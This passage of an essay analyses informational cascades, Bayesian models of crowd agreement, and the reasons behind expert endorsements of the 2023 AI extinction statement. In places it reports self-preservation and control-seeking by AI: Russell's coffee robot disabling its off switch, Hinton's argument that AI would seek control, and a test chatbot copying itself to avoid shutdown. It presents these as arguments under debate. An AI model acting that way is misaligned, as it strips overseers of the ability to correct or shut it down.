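Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept that it can be rational to follow the crowd even when this makes the group less reliable. But they object to the usual view that people who stick with their own evidence are irrational and that the group benefits from their errors. They argue that such people are too common for this explanation to be satisfying. In one laboratory version of the urn game, when the ball a participant drew conflicted with their total evidence, 26% of guesses followed the ball. In another experiment, professional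 traders declined to start a cascade 51% of the time, compared with 39% for students, and earned about as much as the students because they avoided more of the wrong cascades.

To show how this could be rational, Rich and Liu simulated a line of ten players. If the third player reports her own ball instead of following her total evidence, her accuracy falls from 74% to 67%, but the accuracy of each of the last six players rises by two or three percentage points. Rich and Liu compare this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, though both would be better off if both cooperated. If a group plays many rounds in a changing order, a player can benefit from reporting her own ball, provided that others do the same.

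They present this as a research programme, and it fits AI researchers better than people who read one alarming article in May 2023. Researchers review one another's work for decades, so they have some reason to cooperate in this way, while most of those readers don't. Still, the model gives a reason not to write off dissenters as stubborn. Stuart Russell warned about superintelligent systems in 2014, when few of his colleagues did, and LeCun declined to sign in 2023 even though many colleagues had. If both were reporting what their own evidence suggested, other people could learn from both, whichever turns out to be right.

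### What a late joiner may reasonably believe

In June 2023, the shopkeeper who has never tested a language model reads that hundreds of experts have signed the extinction statement, and he becomes more worried. Philosophers disagree about what could justify a belief like his, which rests entirely on other people's word. *The Nature of Testimonial Justification* (2014), a doctoral thesis, separates explanations that appeal to the hearer's own reasons from those that appeal to the processes that form his belief. Evidentialists take roughly the first approach and reliabilists the second.

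An evidentialist asks what the shopkeeper's evidence supports. He knows that many informed people say they are worried. If he has no reason to suspect copying, he is right to raise his credence, even if much of the agreement is an illusion. Kuran and Sunstein describe a similar case, in which two people call Love Canal dangerous and a third, who privately doubts it, agrees to avoid seeming callous. A newcomer who hears all three becomes alarmed, though she would have felt safe if she had known about the hidden doubts. Her belief is reasonable given what she could hear. Once the shopkeeper learns that some signers relied on others or signed for appearances, he has to give their signatures less weight.

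Evidentialists can still disagree about how much evidence the shopkeeper needs before he trusts the experts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), reductionists deny that testimony has any authority of its own, so its reliability has to rest on other sources such as perception, memory and inference. A reductionist shopkeeper has decent grounds for trusting Hinton about how neural networks learn, but much weaker grounds for trusting him about human extinction, because nobody has a track record of predicting it. Anti-reductionists let a hearer believe what he is told unless he has some reason to doubt it. But in June 2023 the shopkeeper could have found such a reason in most newspapers, since prominent AI researchers were disagreeing in public.

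Reliabilists count a belief as justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can tell. In the urn game, late players who follow the crowd are right about 80% of the time, so a reliabilist could call their beliefs justified even if they never think about why the crowd agrees. Outside the game, it is hard to say which process to assess. The shopkeeper was believing what hundreds of relevant experts had signed, which sounds fairly reliable, but he was also believing the most frightening story on the front page, which doesn't. If the second process is the one to assess, his belief was unjustified from the start, even though he had no way of knowing it.

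### The calm before 2023 could also have been a cascade

Someone who thinks people worried too little about AI before 2023 can argue in the same three steps that calm about AI spread as a cascade, that cascades spread beliefs whether or not they are true, and that the calm was therefore mistaken. This argument is exactly as good as the one against the alarm, and their conclusions can't both be right.

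Kuran and Sunstein explain how people could be wrongly reassured about a danger. If the first reports suggest that a spill is harmless, anyone who raises the alarm looks foolish, so people with worrying information keep it to themselves and others hear only reassurance. In a footnote, they add that this process can hide very serious dangers and may account for large numbers of premature deaths. They also imagine a world in which global warming is a grave problem, but people who say so "get treated as fanatics" and those who privately agree stay silent.

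They even expect that the same facts can sustain very different beliefs. They point out that most people in France accepted nuclear power while many in the United States feared it. If the reactors are about equally safe, at least one public misjudged the danger, but calling both attitudes cascades wouldn't show which.

There is some evidence of a similar silence about AI. Kuran and Sunstein recommend anonymous polls to find out whether social pressure is distorting public opinion, and the AI Impacts surveys come close to that. The 5% medians from before the surge fit Hendrycks's claim that people were hiding their concern. They also fit a more ordinary explanation: researchers who thought catastrophe was unlikely but possible had no particular occasion to bring it up. A cascade of calm is therefore a serious possibility, but the surveys don't establish that one happened.

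In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) observes that people often reject what others tell them by attributing biases to them, and asks how often this can rationally protect a belief when others disagree. The words "Including Ourselves" are a useful warning here. An investor who dismisses alarmed researchers as victims of a social contagion, or a worried researcher who dismisses sceptics as conformists, should ask how many of their own friends and colleagues think as they do.

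### Whether alarm spreads more easily than calm

The best reply to this symmetry is that the media favour alarm over calm. "AI could kill us all" is more likely to make a front page than "AI will probably be fine". Kuran and Sunstein make the general point that most newspapers and television stations tend to emphasise danger over security because they want a larger audience. Officials have a similar bias, since one who thinks a spill is harmless may still sound worried to avoid blame if others come to see it as harmful. So alarm can spread further than calm on the same amount of evidence.

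This is a good reason to give heavy coverage less weight, but not to count it as evidence against the alarm. Suppose a reader thinks that 20% of alarms like this one are well founded, and that newspapers give heavy coverage to 80% of the well-founded alarms and 60% of the unfounded ones. When she sees heavy coverage, her credence that the alarm is well founded should rise from 20% to 25%. If newspapers covered both kinds equally, it should stay at 20%. It should fall below 20% only if newspapers were more likely to give heavy coverage to unfounded alarms than to well-founded ones. Perhaps they sometimes are, since a false story can be more exciting than a true one, but a general preference for stories about danger doesn't show that.

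The comparison also overlooks that calm can last without media coverage, as long as nobody raises the subject. Kuran and Sunstein note that the media can leave people ignorant of a genuine danger by neglecting it. They complain that breast cancer and indoor air pollution got comparatively little attention for years, although both did far more harm than the scares they discuss. Editors favour dangers that are easy to picture. Before ChatGPT, extinction from AI offered them no victims, no footage and no product that readers could try, so the same preference that helped the alarm in 2023 may have held it back in 2015.

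People can also promote calm. Kuran and Sunstein write that when environmental groups publicise an oil spill, oil and shipping companies respond with stories about environmentalists who raised false alarms.

Media bias matters most for judging the wider public's concern, since many people heard about the risk from the news. It matters much less for AI researchers, whose anonymous estimates of the risk didn't rise.

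## Working out how much evidence a cascade carries

An outsider who learns that a crowd formed through an informational cascade shouldn't dismiss its view, because the first people to join acted on their own evidence. But she also shouldn't treat every member's opinion as independent evidence. In a simple model, she can calculate how much the crowd should change her own view, and the change is usually small.

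### Ann, Bob and Carol

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch set out the model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). People decide one after another whether to endorse a claim, for example that some danger is real. Each starts out thinking the claim is 50% likely to be true. Each also has a private signal, worrying or reassuring, that is correct with probability p, independently of the others. People see what earlier people chose but not their signals. Anyone still at exactly 50% when it is their turn to choose tosses a coin.

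Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the research that followed, call the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol:

- Ann has only her own signal. She endorses the claim if it is worrying and declines if it is reassuring, so everyone can tell what it was.
- Bob knows Ann's signal and his own. Suppose Ann endorsed. If his signal is worrying too, he endorses. If it is reassuring, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.
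- Carol sees that both of them endorsed. Ann's signal was certainly worrying and Bob's probably was, though he may have tossed a coin. Together they outweigh any single signal, so Carol endorses even if her own is reassuring.

No one can infer Carol's signal from her choice, so the fourth person faces the same decision she did, and so does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had both declined, everyone would decline for the same reason. If they had split, their choices would cancel out and Carol would have only her own signal to go on, as Ann did.

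Cascades start quickly. The chance that none has begun after ten people is below 0.1%, even if each signal is barely more accurate than a coin flip. The order of the signals can also decide the outcome. If the first four are worrying, worrying, reassuring and reassuring, everybody endorses, but if the two reassuring ones come first, everybody declines, even though the group has the same information.

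### The likelihood ratio

If the claim is true, Ann endorses it with probability p. If she does, Bob also endorses it whenever his signal is worrying and half the time when it isn't, so he endorses it with probability (1+p)/2. Both therefore endorse it with probability p(1+p)/2. If the claim is false, that probability is (1−p)(2−p)/2. They split with probability p(1−p) whether the claim is true or false, so a split is not evidence either way, and the process starts again.

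The probability that a cascade is correct is the chance of a correct one divided by the chance of any cascade at all:

p(p+1) / (2(1−p+p²))

An outsider who wants to update her own credence needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a cascade of endorsements is if the claim is true than if it is false:

p(1+p) / ((1−p)(2−p))

When each signal is right 70% of the time, the ratio is 1.19/0.39, or about 3. Carol endorses the claim whether it is true or false, so her endorsement doesn't change the ratio. The same is true of every later follower, so the ratio stays at about 3 however many people join.

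An outsider who gives a 1% chance to AI causing an extinction-level outcome has odds of 1 to 99. If she sees a cascade of worried people and recognizes it as one, then with p = 0.7 her odds rise to about 3 to 99, or a credence of 3%. The result is the same whether the crowd has ten members or ten thousand.

If she could see ten independent signals instead, eight worrying and two reassuring, the two reassuring ones would cancel two of the others. Each of the remaining six multiplies her odds by 0.7/0.3, and together they multiply them by about 161. Her credence would go from 1% to 62%. (An eight-to-two split is a little lucky. If the claim is true, seven to three is more typical, and that would take her to 23%.)

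| Accuracy of one signal | Chance that a cascade is right | Likelihood ratio of a cascade | Outsider's 1% after the cascade | Outsider's 1% after ten visible signals, 8 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63% | 1.7 | 1.7% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 3.1 | 3% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 15.5 | 14% | over 99.9% |

In every row, the whole crowd carries only about as much information as 1.3 fully independent opinions, a figure called its effective number of opinions. At p = 0.7, an outsider who mistook ten endorsers in a cascade for ten independent worrying signals would raise their probability estimate from 1% to 98%.

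The previous section's urn game is nearly the same model with p = 2/3, except that an undecided player goes with her own ball instead of tossing a coin. This makes the second guess more revealing, which is why late players in the urn game were right 80% of the time, compared with 71% in the coin-toss version.

### Starting odds and other simplifications

It is strange to assume that everyone starts at 50% on AI extinction. Suppose instead that everyone starts at 1%, like the outsider, and signs a warning only if their credence reaches 2%. With p = 0.7, a worrying signal takes Ann to 2.3%, so she signs. A reassuring signal takes her to 0.4%, so she doesn't, and after that even a worrying signal only gets Bob back to 1%. Nobody signs if the first person gets a reassuring signal, whereas a cascade of signatures needs two people in a row to get worrying ones.

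In this version the group ends up silent 38% of the time even if the danger is real, compared with 25% when everyone starts at even odds. A cascade of signatures is also stronger evidence, and would take the outsider's probability to about 5% instead of 3%. So how strongly a crowd's agreement counts as evidence depends partly on how sceptical its members were to begin with.

The model also allows only two possible states, so enough independent signals will push anyone towards 0% or 100%. Evidence about AI may not work like that. If everything people know by the end of 2026 supports a risk of 5%, pooling that knowledge won't produce certainty. The 62% illustrates how much more evidence independent signals can carry than a cascade, and it isn't an estimate of the risk from AI.

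Finally, people in the model know p, but nobody knows how accurate AI researchers' judgements about human extinction are. If they are barely better than chance, a cascade of them provides almost no evidence. For example, at p = 0.51, late joiners are right 51.3% of the time.

### Whether people behave like this

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt first produced informational cascades in a laboratory, in an experiment they published in 1997. Participants played a version of the urn game, guessing in a random order and earning money for correct guesses. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and got cascades again. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) reports that most of Anderson and Holt's participants acted rationally but many did not.

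*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker 2010) later pooled data from 13 such experiments to see how people depart from the model. The data covered 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people, according to a passage Hanson quotes in *The Wisdom Of Others*. When following others was the better choice, participants failed to do so more often than not. On average, they went against their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, though anything above even odds should have been enough.

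Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, think this overstates the problem. Weizsäcker estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had told participants the true values. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used those values on a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions. When following others was the better choice, participants did so 60% of the time, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time. They still relied too much on their own signals, but this cost them little, since even when they should have followed others, they earned 87% of what the best choices would have paid.

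This stubbornness makes real crowds more informative than the crowd in the model. Suppose that followers with a reassuring signal join a worried crowd only 60% of the time and otherwise follow their own signal. With p = 0.7, each further endorsement then multiplies the outsider's odds by about 1.2 instead of 1. Ten in a row after Ann's and Bob's would take her from 3% to about 19%. The 60% averages over very different situations, so this figure is rough, but it does mean that followers add some evidence.

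It also assumes that she can see the people who declined. An open letter lists only those who signed, so ten names don't show that ten people in a row endorsed it. In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model in which people see how many others have adopted something, but not how many have rejected it, and don't know their own position in the sequence. In a large population, a cascade of adoption then forms whether or not the claim is true, so its formation is no evidence for the claim. People who know roughly how late they are can infer more, because a short list at a late stage suggests that many people declined.

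More recent experiments support the idea that larger groups are not always more accurate. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), 606 people guessed over twenty rounds whether an urn was mostly red or mostly green. Each person got a new draw every round, which matched the urn's main color 60% of the time. This differs from the simple model because the same people keep guessing and watching one another. Participants who saw the other members' guesses but not their draws did better than people working alone, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When participants could also see everyone's draws, the larger groups did better.

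Agranov and colleagues also describe an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which four people at a time made choices after seeing what earlier groups had chosen. The people in each group had relied on the same predecessors, so their choices reflected much of the same information, and participants failed to correct for this. They would have done much better using only their own signals.

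### What makes a crowd worth more or less

A slightly better-informed first mover makes the crowd's agreement weaker evidence. If Ann's signal is 71% accurate and everyone else's is 70%, Bob follows Ann when their signals disagree instead of tossing a coin. Everyone after him follows her too, so the crowd's view depends only on her signal and is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. If Ann's accuracy were 95%, the crowd's view would still depend only on her signal, but its endorsement would raise the outsider's probability estimate from 1% to 16%. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which limits this kind of influence.

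The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement did roughly the opposite by first showing the text to Hinton and a few other prominent experts. If later signers were simply deferring to those experts, the value of the list depends heavily on how much more the experts knew about extinction risk than everyone else.

A better-informed person who comes later can break a cascade, and her dissent may be stronger evidence than the agreement before it. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of two tourists who choose a restaurant and a local who refuses to eat there. A fourth person should follow the local. Even if he doesn't know who is local, the refusal suggests it, because a tourist would have been more likely to copy the others. Some people dissent because they overrate their own judgement, but mild overconfidence can still help the group, since it makes people act on their own signals.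 If Bob always follows his own signal, later members of a cascade at p = 0.7 are right 84% of the time instead of 75%.

Information also has to be easy enough to get that people bother to get it. Reading the arguments about AI risk takes days, and someone who expects to side with the crowd whatever she finds has little reason to start. In the model, if getting a signal takes any effort or money at all, nobody after Ann will get one, and the crowd's agreement again carries exactly as much evidence as one signal.

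#### Probabilities and reasons

Much of the trouble comes from signatures being yes-or-no. Suppose people state a probability instead, and Ann says 70% because her signal is worrying. Bob then says 84% if his signal is worrying too and 50% if it isn't, so Carol knows both signals. Carol's number then reveals her own signal, and the group keeps learning from each new speaker.

The scale has to be fine enough, though. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people with p = 0.7 who must choose among 0%, 50% and 100%, and who lose more the further they are from the truth. Ann picks 50% whatever her signal is, to avoid a large error, so nobody learns anything from her and everyone else picks 50% too. With five options, the typical error of a late joiner falls from 50 percentage points to under 20. If signals are very weak, even 49 options are no better than three. Researchers who round their estimates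 of extinction risk to 5% or 10% may hide small differences in the same way.

Stated probabilities can also mislead people who forget that one person's estimate may already include another's. Suppose Ann has said 70% and Bob, who heard her, has said 84%. Carol's own signal is reassuring, so she should say 70%. If she treats the two numbers as independent, she counts Ann's signal twice and arrives at 84%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. The review discusses a model by Eyster and Rabin in which everyone makes it, and people become very confident in mistaken beliefs even though they can see one another's exact opinions.

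Published reasons help more, because they let later people examine the signals directly. If everyone could see all the earlier signals, the group would eventually settle on the truth. But a wrong cascade can form and last forever even if each person learns the private signal of the person just before her. A reader of the 2023 statements who wanted more than a headcount would have needed the signers' arguments and the time to check them.

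Seeing what other people conclude can be useful even when all the evidence is public. In Agranov and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw everyone's draws and everyone's guesses chose correctly about 5% more often than those who saw only the draws. The guesses contained no extra information, but people are imperfect at weighing evidence. When the draws were nearly balanced, participants relied on others' guesses and made fewer mistakes.

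#### Signing for approval

If people sign only to win approval, they sign whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the outsider should stay at 1%. Motives are usually mixed, though. Suppose half of those who receive a letter would sign it to win approval, and the other half follow a private signal with p = 0.7. One signature then multiplies the outsider's odds by 1.3, compared with 2.3 if everyone were sincere. A refusal is still as strong evidence as it would be if everyone were sincere, because only a sincere person with a reassuring signal would refuse.

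When researchers are under pressure to keep quiet, a signature is still full evidence of concern, but silence is weaker evidence that someone isn't worried. If Hendrycks was right that worried researchers had been hiding their views, someone who spoke up about extinction in 2015 gave better evidence than someone who said the same thing in June 2023, when it was much more acceptable.

Hung and Plott tested such incentives. Substantial cascades formed when they paid participants more for agreeing with the majority than for being right. Cascades were much rarer when they paid everyone according to whether the majority was right, because each person then had a reason to help the others by revealing her own signal.

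### Why cascades break easily, and what survival means

Later members add no evidence in the model, so a cascade with a million members rests on as little evidence as it did when Carol joined, and a small piece of news can break it. Suppose a worried crowd is in a cascade at p = 0.7 when one reassuring piece of public evidence arrives, as reliable as any one person's signal. The evidence behind the cascade falls from a ratio of 3.1 to 1.3. The next person will now decline if her own signal is reassuring, so the cascade is broken. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) show that public evidence slightly weaker than a single private signal can be enough to break a cascade.

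Growers in a New Mexico village took up a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. Between 1945 and 1947, the share of growers using it rose from zero to 60%. Two years later the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse.

Cascades are fragile, so new public evidence can overturn a mistaken one. If each person's private signal is right 75% of the time (p = 0.75) and there is no public evidence, a cascade is right 81% of the time. If one piece of public evidence arrives per thousand decisions on average, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 86% of the time. With ten pieces, this rises to 98%.

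It is informative when a cascade survives contrary evidence, because that evidence made people consult their own signals again. In the example above, the reassuring news alone lowers the outsider's estimate from 3% to 1.3%. If the next person still endorses the claim, that person's signal must have been worrying, and the outsider's estimate returns to 3%. After that, people again endorse the claim whatever their own signals, so the outsider learns nothing from further endorsements until more contrary news arrives.

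This only works if the news could have changed people's minds. Evidence that supports the crowd's view doesn't test the crowd. The outsider should take account of that evidence directly, but she shouldn't count the crowd's continued agreement as further support. A crowd held together by a desire for approval may also ignore evidence against its view, since the pressure to conform grows with the crowd's size. So may a crowd whose members mistake one another for independent thinkers, because each new member makes the rest more confident.

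The end of a cascade is not strong evidence either. In their review, Bikhchandani and colleagues work through a case in which people know there is a 5% chance that the truth has just changed. This suspicion is enough to make them use their own signals again, and the crowd reverses more than 9% of the time. Public interest in AI extinction had faded by early 2026, but in this model a crowd can reverse like that even if the risk has not changed.

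## Looking for independent reasons behind the 2023 endorsements

The first 350 or so signatures on the extinction statement are stronger evidence if more of the signers had reasons of their own. The list of names doesn't show how many did, but several of the best-known signers and critics explained their reasons in writing, and some had put their views on record years earlier.

### Four kinds of endorsement

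A person can come to endorse a warning in four ways:

| Kind | What happens | Trace it tends to leave | What it adds for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | She takes the word of people who have already endorsed it | No earlier statement, a change of mind after prominent names signed, reasons that mention those names | Little beyond what those people already supplied |
| Shared event | She reacts to something everyone can see, such as GPT-4 | A change soon after the event, whoever had signed by then | The event, counted once, plus her skill in interpreting it |
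| Disclosure | She voices a belief she already held, because it has become safer to do so | Private or anonymous statements from before, and no recent change in credence | Evidence of what people believed earlier |
| Own analysis | She finds a reason for herself | Dated work of her own, or reasons that others hadn't given | A largely separate opinion |

Most real endorsements are mixtures, so it helps to sort a person's reasons instead of the person:

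1. Write down exactly what she endorsed, and when.
2. Look for anything she said on the subject before 2023.
3. Split her stated reasons into parts and ask where she got each one.
4. Compare the date she changed her mind with the dates of public events and prominent endorsements. In 2023 these were GPT-4 on 14 March, Bengio's signature on the pause letter on 29 March, Hinton's departure from Google at the start of May and the extinction statement on 30 May.
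5. Check her account against a record she couldn't revise afterwards, since people often misremember why they changed their minds.

### Hinton

For fifty years, Hinton assumed that artificial neural networks would get better as they became more like brains. In Brindle's interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, published the week Hinton announced he was leaving Google, he said his latest research had "precipitated my concerns". He had been trying to run neural networks on analog hardware, which uses much less energy than digital computers. Each analog chip behaves slightly differently, so a network has to learn the quirks of the chip it runs on. Hinton tried a learning method that could do this, but at scale it worked much worse than backpropagation, the standard method on digital computers.

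Hinton then realised that thousands of copies of one digital model can study different data and, because they are identical, pool what they learn, exchanging trillions of bits each time. People have to teach one another through language, which he estimated carries a few hundred bits per sentence. He concluded that digital intelligence might be the better kind.

A year later, Hinton described the order of events in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). He said he became scared at the beginning of 2023. Around March he started talking to other worried people, including the machine learning researcher Roger Grosse, and they encouraged him to go public. By this account, his own analysis changed his belief, and other people influenced his decision to speak about it. A shared event also played a part, because he told Brindle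 that his research results came at the same time as GPT-4 and PaLM, a Google language model. The dates don't match exactly, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March, but both accounts put his research first.

The argument about identical copies gives a reason to expect very capable machines, but not harmful ones. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports a second argument from Hinton that does address harm. He expected that someone would let AI systems create their own subgoals, and that a system would soon notice that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", because control helps with almost any other goal. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence and had been making the argument for years, so here Hinton was endorsing an existing argument.

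Some of Hinton's later evidence was second-hand too. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) examines his story about a chatbot that faced being shut down. He concluded from it, "They want to survive like we do." The researchers had instructed the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and had spelled out how it might copy itself to another server. Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in a document Anthropic published about its Claude 4 models.

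### Bengio

In August 2023, Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument that machines might pursue goals people didn't intend. But he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, so he carried on with his work.

When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, an ability he had described in his own papers as missing from such systems. He had also spent over two years working on a method that might supply it. For these reasons, he revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then read more of the safety research and concluded that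 nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

An online exchange from 2019 provides a check on this story. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Bengio wrote that it wasn't clear people could solve the problem of misaligned goals, though it seemed reasonable to think they would. He also wrote that such machines were "not for tomorrow". So he knew the argument and took it seriously four years before the surge, and what mainly changed in 2023 was how soon he expected the problem to arise.

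Bengio credits a talk Hinton gave in May 2023 with explaining why machines that match human intelligence would soon exceed it. That is deference of a careful sort, but it can't explain why he signed the pause letter, which he did in March, before Hinton spoke out. (The two men have known each other for decades, so a private conversation might have played a part.)

Hinton and Bengio therefore had partly separate reasons for expecting very capable AI sooner, though both were also reacting to GPT-4. An outsider can give their agreement about timing some extra weight. Their agreement about danger adds much less, because both relied on much the same argument for it, and an outsider would do better to examine that argument.

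### Russell and LeCun

Russell, who also signed the extinction statement, had warned nine years earlier that very capable AI systems with the wrong values could cause "species-ending problems" (*Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge; Russell, 2014). He credited the point to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others, so his warning drew on other people's work. But he had no crowd to follow in 2014, and the events of 2023 can't explain a view he had already published.

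In the 2019 debate, Russell reduced the argument to a toy problem. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance, say 2%, that a nearby human will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the robot leaves the button alone, it delivers the coffee 98% of the time. If it presses the button, it always does. Pressing is therefore the best policy, although nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or any wish to dominate. Russell was right to call this "a simple mathematical observation", and its truth doesn't depend on how many people endorse it. It is still unclear how closely real systems will resemble the robot.

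LeCun thinks they won't. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had started the debate with an article, Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. AI systems didn't evolve by natural selection, so they have no such drive unless someone builds it in. Against the coffee robot, LeCun made several more points:

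- The robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Designers would have to be very foolish to leave out a safeguard, such as a large penalty for harming people. He compared this to building cars without brakes.
- If unexpected bad behaviour appeared, people could change the machine's objective.
- A second machine, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing resources.

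Russell answered that designers give machines the wrong objective all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that a company had given a very powerful system a bad objective and noticed only later. LeCun could say that the example also supports his own view, since Facebook did fix the objective.

Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell wasn't willing to take the remaining risk. If so, they disagreed partly about how much risk is tolerable, and people who put the risk at 0.1% and 5% could have held quite similar technical views. But LeCun also wrote that threats to human existence "have to be explicitly designed as such", which sounds like a real disagreement about the probability.

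LeCun's reasons barely changed in 2023. Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* reports that he told the BBC that fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines". In October he called the idea that AI could wipe out humanity "preposterous" and described current models as less intelligent than a cat, according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023). By the same test that favours Russell, LeCun's refusal to sign was independent of the crowd. But the dates alone can't show whether someone whose view stayed the same through ChatGPT and GPT-4 was right from the start or wasn't responding to the evidence.

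### A signer who didn't expect extinction

Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed the statement and had second thoughts within days. On 1 June, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the statement as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons as serious risks that don't justify panic. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and said he should learn not to sign group statements.

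In a talk a month earlier, he had listed AI among technologies that could have catastrophic consequences, and in a 2018 book he had written that he was less worried about AI than about other risks because people would see new dangers coming. His signature therefore came from his own analysis, but he had not been analyzing the claim that AI poses a serious chance of extinction, so it is a mistake to count his signature as a vote for that claim.

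Nobody knows how many other signers were like him. On the day the statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, guessed that most signers thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need a major scientific advance. They accepted that the year's leap in capabilities might have made rogue AI more likely, but they objected to prioritizing it because they thought other AI risks were as important and much more urgent.

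Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do dispute the probability in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, calling it extremely low. They point out that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, by hunting or by changing the environment. AI can't currently do any of these without human help, because people mine the metals, build the chips and run the power plants. They think it would become dangerous only in a fully automated economy, and that people could step in at many points on the way there.

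LeCun doubts that AI would have a motive, while Richards and colleagues doubt that it would have the means. These different reasons are good evidence of independent thought. But the critics also shared the assumption that the dangerous systems were far away. LeCun compared the 2019 debate to arguing about the sex of angels, because nobody had even the beginnings of a design. If that assumption was wrong, several of them were wrong together, just as Hinton, Bengio and Russell would be if instrumental convergence turned out to matter little in practice.

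### How many opinions 350 signatures are worth

Statisticians have a simple formula for this problem. Suppose each signer's estimate of the risk contains some error of her own and some error that she shares with others, for instance because they all read the same book. Averaging the estimates cancels the individual errors but not the shared ones. If ρ is the average correlation between two signers' errors, then n signers carry as much information as this many independent ones:

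n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

To see why, let σ² be the variance of one person's error. The average of n correlated estimates has variance σ²(1+(n−1)ρ)/n, and the average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting these variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

| Average correlation ρ | 35 signers | 350 signers | 31,810 signers (as for the pause letter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 350 | 31,810 |
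| 0.05 | 13 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If signers' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent opinions can't exceed 1/ρ, however many people sign. At ρ = 0.3, going from 35 signatures to 350 raises that number only from 3.1 to 3.3. Suppose a single signer's estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points. The average of 350 estimates would typically be off by about 5.5 points at ρ = 0.3, compared with about half a point if the estimates were independent.

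The figures of 3 and 19 opinions are only illustrations, because nobody has measured ρ for the signers. Measuring it would require many similar questions with known answers, and there are none about human extinction. The correlation also has to be between the signers' errors, since two signers who agree because both are right don't make each other less informative.

The formula also assumes that everyone is equally accurate and gives a numerical estimate, whereas a signature is a yes or no to a vague sentence. It doesn't account for people who saw the statement and declined to sign, or for an error that pushes everyone the same way because the organisers approached worried people first.

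It also assumes that the outsider takes a simple average, which can waste most of the information. Suppose 340 of the signers copied one person and the other ten thought for themselves. The simple average then carries only as much information as 1.06 independent opinions, because the copied view makes up nearly all of it. If the outsider can identify the ten and count the copied view once, she has eleven independent opinions. So the written reasons of a few people can be more informative than hundreds of extra names.

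#### Whether a follower's opinion adds anything

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, whether or not it's true. Goldman argues that their agreement is no further evidence, because you can predict it once you know what the guru thinks. A follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower has some independent ability to tell when the guru is wrong.

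David Coady objected in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that followers choose whom to follow. Someone who can't assess arguments about neural networks may still be a good judge of which researchers deserve trust, and her choice of Hinton over LeCun then carries information. Jennifer Lackey argued in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that people can depend on a source and still think for themselves, by checking whether it is reliable, watching for signs of error and taking responsibility for what they end up believing. She thinks blind followers are rare, so the number of people who agree usually matters.

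The disagreement is partly about how common each kind of follower is, and a likelihood ratio can describe each kind. A signer who trusts Hinton but would notice some of his mistakes might endorse 90% of his true claims and 60% of his false ones. Her agreement would then multiply the outsider's odds that a claim is true by 90/60, or 1.5. A blind disciple endorses true and false claims equally often, so his agreement leaves the odds unchanged.

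Bengio is a good example of what Lackey had in mind. He took the argument about misaligned goals from Russell but rejected the conclusion that it was urgent for four years, so he clearly wasn't copying. Andrew Ng's letter *Existential Risk?*, written a week after the statement, shows the same independence in a skeptic, since he remained unconvinced even though AI scientists he respected had signed.

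### Beliefs people already held

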